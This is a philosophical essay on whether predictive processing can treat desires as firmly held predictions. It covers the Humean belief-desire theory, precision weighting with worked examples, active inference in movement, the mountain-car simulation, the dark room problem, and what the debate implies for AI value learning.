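# If desires are predictions: predictive processing and the learning of human goals

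## What does it mean to say that a desire is a prediction?

Predictive processing is a theory in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error in those predictions. It started as an account of perception, but its defenders, most prominently the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, have extended it to movement and then to choice. Some of them conclude that a desire is a prediction that the brain holds too firmly to revise, so a theory of the mind doesn't need desires as a separate ingredient. Economics, most philosophy of action and much of artificial intelligence rest on the assumption that what a person expects and what a person wants are different things. The disagreement matters to anyone trying to build a machine that infers what people want from what they do.

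A thirsty woman gets up from her desk, walks to the kitchen and pours herself a glass of water. The familiar explanation is that she wants to drink and believes there is water in the kitchen. The explanation needs both parts, since the desire gives her a reason to get up and the belief gives her a reason to go to the kitchen rather than the cellar.

The rival explanation has only one part, a prediction. Her brain predicts "I will have drunk", which amounts to predicting a wet mouth and a body with enough water in it. Her present sensations don't match the prediction. Her brain keeps it anyway, and she makes it true by walking to the kitchen and drinking. Yon, Heyes and Press, who are critics of the idea, describe how it would apply to a hungry rat in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. In their example, the rat presses a lever because it expects itself to press, and it expects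 that because it expects not to be hungry in the future.

### Beliefs, desires and the Humean theory

A belief and a desire can have the same content. The woman can believe that the glass is full, and she can also want it to be full. If the glass turns out to be empty, her belief is wrong and she should drop it, but nothing is wrong with her desire, and she should fill the glass. Philosophers call this difference the direction of fit, meaning that a belief should change to match the world, while the world should change to match a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperative ones, but adds that philosophers do not agree on what the comparison literally means.

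One reading is about what ought to happen, as in the example of the glass. Another, the causal reading, is about what tends to happen. Smith (1987) takes the causal reading in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to survive the perception and disposes the person to bring it about. The choice of reading affects how plausible it looks to reduce desires to predictions. A prediction that survives contrary evidence and leads to action counts as a desire on the causal reading. On the reading about what ought to happen, we still need to explain why the brain ought to keep a prediction that the evidence contradicts.

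The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, holds that action needs both a belief and a desire, and that neither reduces to the other. Davidson gave the theory a much-cited modern form in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include urges, cravings, moral views, social conventions and long-term goals. They need not involve any judgement that the action is worth doing. A man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea, even when he gives in. Davidson also held that the pro attitude and the belief together cause the action. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example,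 a thirsty woman might go to the kitchen just because she wants to overhear a telephone call.

Anti-Humeans deny that desires are a separate kind of state that alone can motivate action. Many of them have had moral judgement in mind, since the thought that one ought to help a stranger can seem enough to make one help. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends a general version, on which to want something is to believe that one has reason to pursue it. Others have proposed hybrid states, "besires", with both directions of fit. Smith objected that no state could have both. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the good reply that the two directions can attach to different contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong does not try to change the world so that racism stops being wrong. The belief goes with a desire for less racism, and a single state could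 coherently be both.

That reply does not carry over easily to the thirsty woman, because "I will have drunk" is supposed to be both what she predicts and what she wants. Yon and colleagues raise a version of this difficulty about reaching for a mug, arguing that a single state cannot represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. A defender can answer that the brain has many predictions at once, about different times, and that "I am thirsty now" is consistent with "I will have drunk in two minutes". This seems right, but many predictions about the near future don't lead anyone to act. A man stuck in traffic who predicts that he will be late does not try to make himself late. Something has to distinguish the predictions that people act to fulfil from the ones they merely make, and defenders propose that the difference is how firmly the brain holds them.

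### Predictions and errors

The theory begins with a problem about perception. A brain has access to the world only through the signals that arrive along its nerves, and it has to work out what is causing them. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, illustrate this problem with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's thought experiment about a person shut in the control room of a giant robot who must steer it through a dangerous world using only its instruments.

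According to predictive processing, the brain uses a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes and the creature's own actions produce what it senses. Formally, the model is a joint probability distribution over all the quantities involved. Given a possible cause (the tap is running), it predicts the sensory input (a hiss and a glitter). The model has many levels. Higher levels track slower and larger-scale things, such as which room this is, lower levels track edges and sounds, and each level predicts the activity of the one below. The difference between predicted and actual input is the prediction error. On the standard account, this error is what travels up the levels and prompts corrections.

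A brain can remove a prediction error by revising its model to fit the input, or by acting on the body and the world until the input fits the model. Suppose the woman reaches to her left for a glass and touches the bare table. She can revise her model by concluding that the glass is somewhere else. If she instead predicts the feel of a glass in her hand, and her hand moves until it closes on one, action has removed the error. She can also act to gather evidence, for example by turning her head to look for the glass. Active inference is the mathematical framework in which perception and action both reduce prediction error or a closely related quantity.

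Wiese and Metzinger list twelve features of predictive processing and regard only the first seven as necessary. One of the seven is the capacity to act so that input fits prediction, which lets an organism regulate things like its blood sugar. None of the seven is the claim that desires are predictions. A scientist can therefore accept predictive processing as an account of how people see and move, and still think that people have desires in addition to predictions.

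### How firmly a brain holds a prediction

The technical term for firmness is precision. A prior is the probability that a model assigns to something before it takes the current evidence into account, and the precision of a prior, or of a piece of evidence, is the inverse of its variance: the narrower the spread, the higher the precision. *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy* glosses precision as the confidence one assigns to a prior belief, or the signal-to-noise ratio one ascribes to the senses. When both prior and sensory noise follow the normal bell curve, Bayes' rule for combining them takes a simple form:

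new estimate = (prior precision × prior mean + sensory precision × observation) / (prior precision + sensory precision)

This is a weighted average, and its derivation shows why reducing error and finding the most probable value are equivalent here. If *m* is the prior mean, *y* is the observation, and *a* and *b* are the precisions of the prior and the observation, then the most probable value *x* minimises *a*(*x* − *m*)² + *b*(*y* − *x*)², the sum of two squared errors weighted by precision. At the minimum, *a*(*x* − *m*) = *b*(*y* − *x*), and solving for *x* gives the weighted average.

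Suppose the woman expects the jug in the fridge to hold 1 litre, with a standard deviation of 0.1 litres, so her prior precision is 1/0.1² = 100. She lifts it, and it feels like half a litre. Judging by weight is rough, with a standard deviation of 0.2 litres and so a precision of 25. Her new estimate is (100 × 1 + 25 × 0.5)/125 = 0.9 litres. If she instead sees the waterline through the glass, with a standard deviation of 0.05 litres and so a precision of 400, the same half-litre reading lowers her estimate to 0.6 litres.

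If the precision of the prior rises to 9,900 and the evidence has a precision of 100, the estimate becomes 0.995 litres. Revision has removed one hundredth of the discrepancy, and while the precisions stay the same, the rest can be removed only by filling the jug. A prediction like this is roughly what the defenders mean by a desire, with "my body has enough water" in place of "the jug is full".

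The formula determines the estimate but doesn't describe movement, so explaining how a leftover error could get a person out of a chair takes a separate account. The shares it gives to the prior and the evidence also always add up to one. Yon and colleagues conclude that precision is zero-sum, so a prediction firm enough to work as a desire cannot also respond to evidence as a belief should. That seems correct for any single prediction about a single quantity. Whether it is a problem for the claim that desires are predictions depends on how the brain divides work among its many predictions.

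Some defenders state the reduction with little hedging. Yon and colleagues quote Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark's claim that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Clark's *Beyond desire?* (2019) presents desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape what the brain predicts, with a single construct serving as both belief and desire. A more recent defence, *Desire and motivation in predictive processing*, centres on expected precision, which is the agent's estimate of how reliably it can predict the results of its own actions, and on the role of feeling in adjusting that estimate.

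Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum point out in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution over a set of states. That definition leaves open the direction of fit, which depends on how the rest of the system uses the distribution. So a proof that goals can take the form of "prior beliefs" may show only that goals can be written as probabilities, which few Humeans would dispute. Junker and colleagues argue that newer models in the tradition, which score plans by a quantity called expected free energy, implicitly reintroduce desires.

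### Why it matters for value learning

Value learning is the name for methods by which an AI system infers what people want, instead of receiving a fixed objective from its designers. (Junker and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, a creature's own learning of new wants.) The usual picture of the person is Humean and has two parts. A world model says what is the case and what each action would cause, and a utility function ranks the possible outcomes by attaching a number to each. The person then chooses, or tends to choose, the action with the highest expected utility:

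expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

Suppose a man walks past his own tap to buy bottled water, and the walk lowers his utility by 2 units. He might value clean water at 10 and illness at −90, and think the tap has a one in ten chance of making him ill. The tap is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 to him, and the shop is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Or he might be sure the tap is safe but dislike the taste, and value tap water at 5 and bottled water at 10. The tap is then worth 5, and the shop is still worth 8. He walks to the shop in both cases. In the first, a helpful assistant should tell him the water is safe if his fear is mistaken, and in the second it should order some bottles.

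The two-part picture lets us express this difference. It assumes that beliefs and desires are independent, so correcting the man's opinion of the tap doesn't change his liking for clean water. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis: "Any values can go with any credences", credences being degrees of belief. They note that Bayesian decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from reward signals) also represent probabilities and values separately, and that the success of these frameworks gives the Humean theory some empirical support.

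If desires are predictions, the independence of beliefs and desires is in doubt. An algorithm designed to fit a world model and a utility function to someone's behaviour will return one of each, however the person's mind works. But the man's wish for bottled water might be an expectation of drinking it, formed by years of doing so. New information about the tap water might then leave his wish unchanged, or might change it along with his beliefs, and the fitted utility function would not indicate either possibility.

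### Three different claims

"Desires are predictions" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject do not always say which they intend.

- The brain has only one kind of state. This is a claim about mechanism, and neuroscience could in principle settle it.
- An observer cannot separate two kinds. This is a claim about evidence: more than one division into beliefs and desires fits everything the observer can see.
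- There is no fact about what a person wants apart from what the person expects. This is a claim about what wanting is.

None of these follows from another. Even if the brain has only one kind of state, an observer might still sort those states by how they behave. The woman's prediction that she will find a glass in the cupboard vanishes when she sees that the cupboard is empty, but her prediction that she will drink persists however often she is reminded that her mouth is dry. There could also still be a fact about what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "interpretationist" family of theories on which a desire is a state of the whole organism, and the organism has it because its behaviour as a whole supports that interpretation. On such a theory, she could want to drink without the desire being a separate part of her brain.

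The example of the man with the bottled water shows that an observer's failure to tell the difference proves little about the other two claims. Nobody can tell from his walk alone whether he distrusts the tap or dislikes the taste. One or the other is still true, and his brain may well store the two kinds of information in different places.

The claim about facts could also be true without the other two, though this is less obvious. Junker and colleagues discuss a simulated agent that keeps its preferences in a separate store and fills the store by counting which outcomes it has met most often. Although the agent has two stores, over time it comes to want whatever it expects. An observer might also still be able to tell wants from other expectations. If a person's wants are the expectations that resist evidence, an observer could find them by offering contrary evidence and seeing which expectations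 stay.

Extra premises can connect the claims. If wanting consists only in what an ideal observer could infer from behaviour, the claim about evidence leads to the claim about facts. The claim about mechanism also leads to the claim about facts if a real desire must be a distinct part of the brain. Philosophers dispute both premises, and a brain scan could not establish either.

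## How could a prediction make a creature act?

A brain that keeps a prediction despite contrary evidence must still turn the resulting error into movement. Optimistic predictive processing is Junker and colleagues' name for the version of the theory that tries to explain this with predictions alone. It treats desires as stubborn predictions that good outcomes are occurring or will occur. So the creature expects its body to be in good order, with a full stomach and a temperature of around 37°C, and expects surroundings in which it can keep its body that way. The account is most detailed for small movements, where its defenders can trace the steps from a prediction to a muscle.

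### Raising an arm

A man sitting at a table raises his arm. The traditional explanation is that his brain works out which muscles have to contract and sends them commands. Adams, Shipp and Friston proposed a replacement in 2013, in *Predictions not commands*:

1. The motor cortex predicts what the man would be feeling if his arm were going up. The important part of the prediction concerns proprioception, the sense of the body's own position, which depends on receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints.
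2. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where it meets the signals coming in from those receptors. At this point they are the signals of an arm at rest.
3. The difference between the two activates a motor neuron, and the muscle contracts. The loop from receptor to spinal cord to muscle is a reflex arc, the kind of loop that a doctor tests by tapping a knee.
4. As the arm rises, the incoming signals get closer to the prediction. When they match it, the error has gone and the push stops.

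The prediction covers the whole path of the movement, not just its end point. It doesn't specify the force in each muscle, because the reflexes set that. So Shipp, Adams and Friston, in *Reflections on agranular architecture*, think "intentions" is a better word than "commands" for the signals the motor cortex sends down.

In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) describe this account in terms of a feedback loop. The prediction is the loop's set point, like the temperature selected on a thermostat. Precision is the gain, which determines how strongly the loop responds to an error of a given size. They find some support for this in neurology. Damage to the pathways from the cortex to the spinal cord makes reflexes brisker, which suggests that signals from the brain normally reduce the gain.

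The physiology doesn't show that the set point is a prediction in any ordinary sense. Parr and colleagues regard their account as largely compatible with older theories of motor control, which describe similar loops but in terms of thresholds or reference values. A Humean can accept all four steps and call the descending signal a goal. Yon and colleagues say few would dispute that creatures achieve goals by reducing errors. The disagreement is over whether the state that sets the goal is also the brain's estimate of where the arm is.

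### Giving the evidence less weight

If the same state both predicts a movement and causes it, sensory evidence can prevent the movement. Signals from the arm also travel up to the brain, and at first they are good evidence that the arm is still on the table. If the brain gives them full weight, it revises "my arm is going up" to "my arm is at rest". The prediction it sends to the spinal cord then matches the signals from the arm, so there is no difference to activate the motor neuron. Wiese (2017) concludes in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* that the brain has to lower its estimate of the precision of these signals just before the movement starts.

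The weighted average works for body temperature as it did for the jug of water. Suppose a creature predicts 37°C and senses 35°C. If the prediction and the evidence have equal precision, the estimate is (37 + 35)/2 = 36, a full degree below the prediction. If the prediction has a precision of 99 and the evidence 1, the estimate is (99 × 37 + 1 × 35)/100 = 36.98, almost two degrees above the sensed temperature. That error remains until the creature warms itself, for example by shivering. The error falls to 0.99 degrees when its body reaches 36°C and to zero at 37°C.

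Reducing the precision of the sensory evidence protects a prediction, but it also weakens the push to act. Action can reduce an error only by changing the incoming signals, as Brown and colleagues note in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, and in the mathematics the push is proportional to the error multiplied by the precision of those signals. Suppose the prediction and the evidence both start with a precision of 99. The estimate is 36 degrees, the error is one degree, and the push to shiver is 99 × 1 = 99. Cutting the precision of the evidence to 1 protects the prediction and raises the error to 1.98 degrees, but the push falls to 1 × 1.98 = 1.98, a fiftieth of what it was.

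Wiese solves this problem in a note about arm movements by distinguishing the error that travels up and revises the brain's estimate from the error that drives the muscle. The first needs a low weight and the second a high one, and both settings are possible at once because the errors occur at different places in the nervous system. So "a desire is a firmly held prediction" is shorthand for a particular arrangement of weights, because holding the prediction firmly would not be enough to move the arm.

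This arrangement also helps explain how people can imagine raising an arm without raising it. That is a puzzle for William James's 1890 theory that the idea of a movement's sensations produces the movement. On Wiese's account, when someone only imagines the movement, the brain also turns down the error that would drive the muscle, so the reflex does not engage.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people discount their sensations while they move. Wiese describes a task in which people feel a force and then try to reproduce it. They press too hard when they use their own finger, but they are accurate when they use a joystick to control a robot. This result also fits a rival theory, in which the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, predicts the sensations that will follow, and dampens whatever it predicted correctly. On that theory, people should dampen only the sensations they can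 predict from their own commands, but people who are moving are also less sensitive to touches from an experimenter, which they can't predict that way.

The evidence from tickling is more mixed. Blakemore and colleagues found in 1999 that people could tickle themselves better when a robot delayed or diverted their movements, as the rival theory implies. When Van Doorn and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 without letting people notice the changes, the changes made no difference to how ticklish the touch felt. They suggest that the robot in the earlier study had drawn people's attention to the sensation. Wiese thinks this explanation needs more testing. Overall, these experiments make it plausible that the brain turns down bodily signals around the time of a movement. But they concern a few seconds of touch and pressure, so they provide little evidence about why someone wants to become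 a doctor.

### From body temperature to long-term goals

To extend the account from reflexes to ambitions, defenders start with homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own temperature, blood sugar and so on. Van de Cruys, in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, treats these regulated states as a small set of expectations that evolution has fixed, because creatures whose bodies strayed too far from them did not survive. A body can correct some errors by itself, for example by shivering when it is cold, but it can't restore its blood sugar without food from its surroundings. The creature therefore has to learn what causes its blood sugar to rise, and those causes can include things as complicated as other people's behaviour.

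The prediction of a healthy body then leads to more specific ones. "My blood sugar is normal" leads to "I am eating lunch", which leads to "I am walking to the canteen", which leads to predictions about the legs. Van de Cruys compares this to the way the concept of an apple leads to predictions of something green and curved. On this account, we call certain states rewarding because creatures expect them and keep returning to them. The usual explanation is the reverse, that creatures keep returning to these states because they are rewarding.

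In *Beyond desire?*, Clark extends the pattern to human choice. Junker and colleagues report that Clark treats desires as "varying forms and time-scales of prediction". The predictions are counterfactual, meaning they concern what the person would observe if she acted in a certain way. A student who wants to be a doctor predicts that she will work in a hospital. This supports the prediction that she will pass her summer exams, which in turn supports the prediction that she will be at her desk tonight. Only the last is close enough to her reflexes to make her move. How strongly each prediction motivates her depends on its precision relative to the others, so on a bad evening she may go to bed because her prediction of being there is more precise than her prediction of being at her desk.

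The explanation now depends on where precision comes from. *Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, addresses this in replying to critics who asked why a creature that minimises error wouldn't just stay in a dark room. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or through parents and friends. Progress also helps, since people take up goals more readily when they are reducing error faster than they expected. The relative precision of predictions can change. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than the expectation of a full stomach.

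The hunger striker is a useful case because a theory of desire has to allow for people who act against their bodily needs. But if the only evidence that her political expectations are more precise than her bodily ones is that she doesn't eat, the theory just redescribes her behaviour. The explanation needs an independent measure of those precisions. Van de Cruys and colleagues make the same complaint of unfalsifiability about theories with separate beliefs and desires. They say that once we specify a creature's body, niche and initial expectations, its behaviour should follow from the attempt to reduce long-term error. Specifying all of that for a human would be a very large task.

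Predictions can lose precision too. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, discovers that she isn't very good at maths, and revises her expectations. An expectation that worked like a goal now works like a belief. They conclude that direction of fit is constantly negotiated and depends on how confident someone is that they can bring about the expected state.

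I doubt that this account covers everything people want. If one child gives up after a bad mark and another studies harder after the same mark, a difference in precision could plausibly explain it. But a third child might conclude that she will never be good at maths and still wish she were. A widow can want her husband back without expecting him to return. In both cases the desire persists without confidence in the outcome. A defender could reasonably say that the theory is only about desires that lead to action, but then it is not a theory of desire in general.

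### A car that expects to reach the summit

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tried to produce goal-directed behaviour from predictions alone. They used the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car has to park at the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine. The car has to first climb the opposite slope, away from the goal, and then use the momentum from rolling back down. Standard methods assign a value to each combination of position and speed and steer the car towards combinations with higher values, but Friston and colleagues did not use such values.

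They first built a training world with extra forces, which they adjusted until cars ended up at the summit. The simulated agent then went through 16 training trials with its ability to act switched off. In each trial, a random push drove the car away from the summit, the extra forces brought it back, and the agent learned the pattern of motion. In effect, it came to expect these forces to carry it to the summit.

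Friston and colleagues then removed the extra forces and switched action on and learning off. The car backed up the opposite slope, gathered speed, climbed the hill and applied a small force to stay there. They also added a disturbance like a strong wind. The agent hadn't learned to expect wind, and its actions cancelled almost all of the effect.

Friston and colleagues then lowered the precision of what the agent had learned. At first the car moved cautiously, rocking backward and forward until it had more speed than it needed. With lower precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and in the end it stopped moving against gravity. They compare this to Parkinson's disease, in which patients lose dopamine and have difficulty moving, and suggest that dopamine might encode precision. Parr and colleagues (2025) similarly hold that losing dopamine lowers the brain's confidence in any particular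 plan.

The simulation shows that an expectation about how things move can replace a value function, even in a problem that requires a detour. The experimenters chose the summit as the goal and tuned the training world to lead there, but this isn't a serious objection, because reinforcement learning systems usually get their rewards from a designer too. It matters more that learning was switched off. After the change, the agent had evidence that the forces it expected no longer existed, and if it could have learned from this, it might have come to expect to be at the bottom of the valley. Friston and colleagues say it would be interesting to see the agent adapt, but their set-up ruled this out. The agent's expectation therefore survived partly because it was precise and partly because the experimenters had stopped it from changing.

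### Useful misrepresentations

Wiese argues that action needs a specific misrepresentation. Before a movement, the brain treats the signals from the arm as less reliable than they are. If it judged their reliability accurately, the man at the table would stay still, unless his brain made the prediction itself much more precise. Brown and colleagues simulated that alternative, and their agent falsely inferred that an outside force was pushing against it, which they connect to delusions in schizophrenia.

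Clark objected that predictive processing identifies attention with the process that optimises precision. On that view, lowering the weight of the signals from the arm just means attending to something else, and it seems odd to call an optimal setting a mistake. Wiese replied that the setting can be optimal for acting and still be wrong about how noisy the signals are. This seems right to me, and it means that precision can't be purely a measure of reliability, because here the brain sets it according to what the man is about to do.

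Wiese leaves open whether "my arm is going up" is itself a misrepresentation before the arm moves. If the prediction is like a desire, calling it false makes no sense, since nobody gets anything wrong by wanting a cup of tea. But this defence isn't available to optimistic predictive processing, in which the same state is also a belief. Junker and colleagues apply Wiese's phrase more broadly, to creatures that must keep expecting food and warmth in places that have little of either. An arm movement makes its prediction true within a second or so, but an animal in a hard winter might hold a false expectation for weeks while also needing an accurate idea of how little food there is.

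People also track their movements as they make them. Yon and colleagues point to experiments in which people reach for something and adjust when an unexpected disturbance throws them off course. Wiese's account allows for some of this, because the brain turns the signals down without switching them off. In the force task, for example, people still feel the pressure of their own finger. The weakened signals may be enough for reaching, but a man who is shivering usually knows that he is cold. To explain his case, the theory needs one state that estimates 35°C and another that predicts 37°C. Both could be predictions, but they would have different jobs, and a Humean would call the first a belief and the second a desire.

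### Two equally precise options

In an old example named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands exactly between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Junker and colleagues argue that optimistic predictive processing has trouble with such cases. If precision supplies the motivating force, and "I am eating from the left bale" is exactly as precise as "I am eating from the right bale", nothing in the theory breaks the tie. Some philosophers think that people break such ties by forming an intention, a third kind of state besides beliefs and desires, but the theory has no such state.

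Clark had already answered a similar challenge from Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole, who argued that someone watching two overlapping films can switch her attention between them at will, even if the signals from both are equally precise. In Junker and colleagues' summary, Clark's *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention* treats the switch as itself a prediction. The viewer predicts that she is seeing the first film, this raises the expected precision of its signals, and so she sees it. Clark is willing to describe that prediction as a desire to see the film.

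For the donkey, the answer would be that some further prediction tips the balance. Junker and colleagues object that the options were then never really equal, and that the theory's defenders are inferring the donkey's preferences from its choice. They give the same response to the suggestion that random noise in the brain could break the tie. I think they dismiss noise too quickly, because a coin toss can settle a choice between two restaurants without making either one better, and a random flicker of neural activity could do the same for the donkey. A plain belief-desire theory has the same difficulty with ties, which is why some philosophers add intentions to it. So Buridan cases are a weak reason to prefer the Humean theory.

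### What sets the precision?

Clark's answer about the films leads to the harder problem of explaining why the viewer predicted seeing the first film rather than the second. If she predicted it because she wanted to see it, a desire has set the precision and the theory hasn't eliminated desires. If something inside her adjusts precision to suit its own purposes, the theory has explained one agent by placing another inside it, which philosophers call the homunculus fallacy. Junker and colleagues accept that context has to affect which predictions take priority, and ask for an account of this that doesn't rely on the person's will.

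Van de Cruys and colleagues say that birth, habit, upbringing and past progress can all set precision without anyone choosing it. They add that a creature's generative model includes expectations about when to act on an error and when to revise the prediction. This avoids the need for an inner agent, but it doesn't explain how priorities shift from one minute to the next.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld try to explain the shifts in *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* (2024). They call predictions that have priority in the brain's hierarchy "first priors". People use their first priors to make sense of a situation through feeling, and feeling helps to reassign precision as circumstances change. A person then experiences her surroundings as full of attractive possibilities for action, so a bakery looks inviting when she is hungry. Van de Cruys had earlier suggested that such feelings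 might track changes in prediction error, and that they are pleasant when error is falling and unpleasant when it is rising. If that is right, walking towards the bakery feels good because it reduces the error about her stomach, and the good feeling raises the precision of the plan without an inner agent having to decide anything.

This improves on the homunculus and may be the best reply available. But the feeling can guide her only because it measures progress towards particular predictions. If falling error about anything counted equally, becoming more certain that the bakery was shut would feel as good as getting bread. The first priors have to keep their priority when the evidence goes against them, and they have to lead to action. On Smith's causal reading of direction of fit, a state that does both is a desire. Clark could accept that description, since *Beyond desire?* aims to explain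 what desires are made of. But then only some predictions would have this special status, and the theory would need to explain how a creature can come to give it to something new.

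## Why would a creature that avoids surprise ever leave a dark room?

Animals don't look for dark, silent, empty rooms and stay in them. But if they act only to reduce prediction error, such a room should suit them very well, because nothing happens there and they could predict their sensations almost perfectly. Philosophers call this the dark room problem, and Junker and colleagues describe it as the main thought experiment behind the charge that predictive processing can't explain motivation without desires.

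Before the dark room became an objection to predictive processing, the mathematician David Mumford suggested in 1992 that the cortex strives for perfect prediction, and compared that state to Nirvana, as Klein notes in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018).

"Surprise" has a technical meaning here: minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation. It can come apart from the feeling of surprise. When a magician produces an elephant on stage, the audience gasps, but a good model of a magic show gives strange events a fair probability. Prediction error sets an upper limit on surprise in the technical sense, so a creature that keeps its errors small also keeps its surprise low. The argument then goes as follows:

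1. Everything a creature does serves to minimise its surprise.
2. A place where nothing changes offers the least surprise.
3. So a creature should go to such a place and stay there.
4. Creatures don't do this, and one that did would starve before it could reproduce.

At least one of the first two claims must be false. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, finds that the argument combines three questions. If a creature doesn't seek darkness, what determines the surroundings it does seek? Why do creatures explore and play when this exposes them to surprises? And once defenders of the theory have answered these questions, does it still have empirical content, or would it fit any behaviour?

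A defender could give up claim 1 and let some actions come from habits, which a creature learns by trial and error without any model of why they work. Sims points out that the theory would then lose its main attraction, a single explanation for perception and action. Clark's version tries to keep that single explanation by having a higher-level model decide when to rely on habit, but then action depends on prediction again and the problem returns. Most defenders therefore reject claim 2.

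### Surprise is relative to a model

Friston rejects the idea that avoiding surprise would keep a creature in a dark room in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a written conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). A dark room has low entropy, meaning that its signals vary little. But surprise also depends on what the creature's model predicts, so a creature that expects light will find darkness surprising.

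Suppose that a cave animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.98 at each glance, and a woodland animal's model gives it 0.02. Each glance at darkness then carries −ln 0.98 = 0.02 nats of surprise for the cave animal and −ln 0.02 = 3.9 nats for the woodland animal, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now compare the room with a wood in which nine glances in ten meet light and one meets shade, which counts as darkness:

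| | Dark room | Wood |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the signal | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average surprise, cave animal | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| Average surprise, woodland animal | 3.9 | 0.41 |

The woodland animal finds the wood far less surprising than the dark room, even though the wood is more variable. Average surprise is the entropy of the signal plus a term for the mismatch between the signal and the animal's model. In the dark room the signal has no entropy, so all of the woodland animal's surprise comes from the mismatch. Friston adds that some species do live in caves, and that evolution has fitted their models to the dark.

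This defeats claim 2, but only while the woodland animal still expects light. Suppose it learns by counting and starts with the equivalent of 50 past glances, 49 at light and one at darkness. If something keeps it in the room for 50 more glances, its probability for darkness rises to 0.51 and its surprise falls to 0.67 nats. After 2,400 glances the probability is 0.98, and the woodland animal is as comfortable in the dark as the cave animal. We therefore still need to explain what makes the animal's model predict light and food to begin with, and what stops it from learning to predict darkness and hunger instead.

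### A deliberate tautology

Thornton posed the problem to Friston as a dilemma. If a theorist may attribute any model to a creature, then every behaviour is unsurprising under some model, and the theory is true by definition. If the creature has no model and only registers how often each signal arrives, the theory is not trivially true, but it predicts that the creature will head for the nearest dark room.

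Friston accepted part of this. He said "the tautology here is deliberate" and compared it to the one in natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. According to his free energy principle, any system that persists can be described as minimising a bound on its surprise. He said the principle characterises living things and is not a mechanism. But he also claimed it has explanatory power, because it implies that a creature must infer the causes of its sensations to survive.

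Klein objects that existing differs from being well adapted. A change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it, and natural selection depends on reproduction, which the free energy principle does little to explain. Sims is more sympathetic, noting that almost nobody denies that natural selection is an empirical theory, even though its central terms are linked by definition. This is a fair point about frameworks in general, but biologists can measure beak length and count offspring without first assuming that the beak was useful. To calculate how surprising a dark room is to an animal, scientists need to know the animal's model, and their main evidence for that model is often the animal's behaviour.

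Thornton illustrated the freedom this leaves with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. A third dislikes plain colour and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

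Friston replied that evolution, or a sensible designer, would keep the robot with the lowest average free energy. Clark agreed that selection limits the choice, but asked what job the robots were judged on and over what period, since he could not find either in the theory. Friston answered that the job is to keep free energy low over time, and that each environment has one optimal inhabitant. Clark doubted this, because many species live in the same wood and there seems to be no fact about which is best.

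Friston, Thornton and Clark ended with some agreement. Friston granted that surprise is "in the eye of the beholder". Thornton had said at the start that the general idea had something importantly right in it. Clark concluded that the dark room holds no attraction for creatures like us, but did not accept that every important feature of a mind reflects minimising free energy, since some might be accidents of evolution and culture. His conclusion about the room seems right, though he takes for granted that we have the expectations we do.

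### Lottery tickets and innate expectations

Even a creature that expects light and food might be too cautious. Sims quotes a challenge from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether a person who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unusual for her. They also ask whether a wolf that finds a glut of deer should eat only its usual amount.

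Sims offers two replies. The first is that a creature unsure which state is best will try several, which looks like exploration. The second is that expectations exist at many levels, so the poor woman may have a deeper expectation of being fed and having resources, which the ticket would fulfil. The second reply explains why she takes the ticket, but it does so by making the deeper expectation behave exactly as a wish for food and money would, and it doesn't explain how she came to have that expectation.

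Sims argues that many deep expectations must be innate, because regularities in the environment are available to every species, so a tendency peculiar to one species, such as a cave animal's attraction to darkness, can't be learned. This doesn't follow, because a mole and a swallow in the same field have very different experiences and could learn different things from them. Still, a newborn animal needs to keep warm before it has had time to learn much, so some innate expectations seem likely.

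Sims then asks why innate expectations don't change when the evidence goes against them, and suggests that some are built into the body. Certain bacteria, for example, have a chemical clock with a cycle of roughly 24 hours and photosynthesise by day. One can treat the clock's rhythm as a prediction of daylight. If a bacterium photosynthesises during its clock's night phase, the by-products reset the clock, much as a prediction error would revise a prediction. The example shows how chemistry could embody an expectation without a brain. But evidence changes this expectation quite readily, so the example doesn't show how a body could go on predicting food through a famine.

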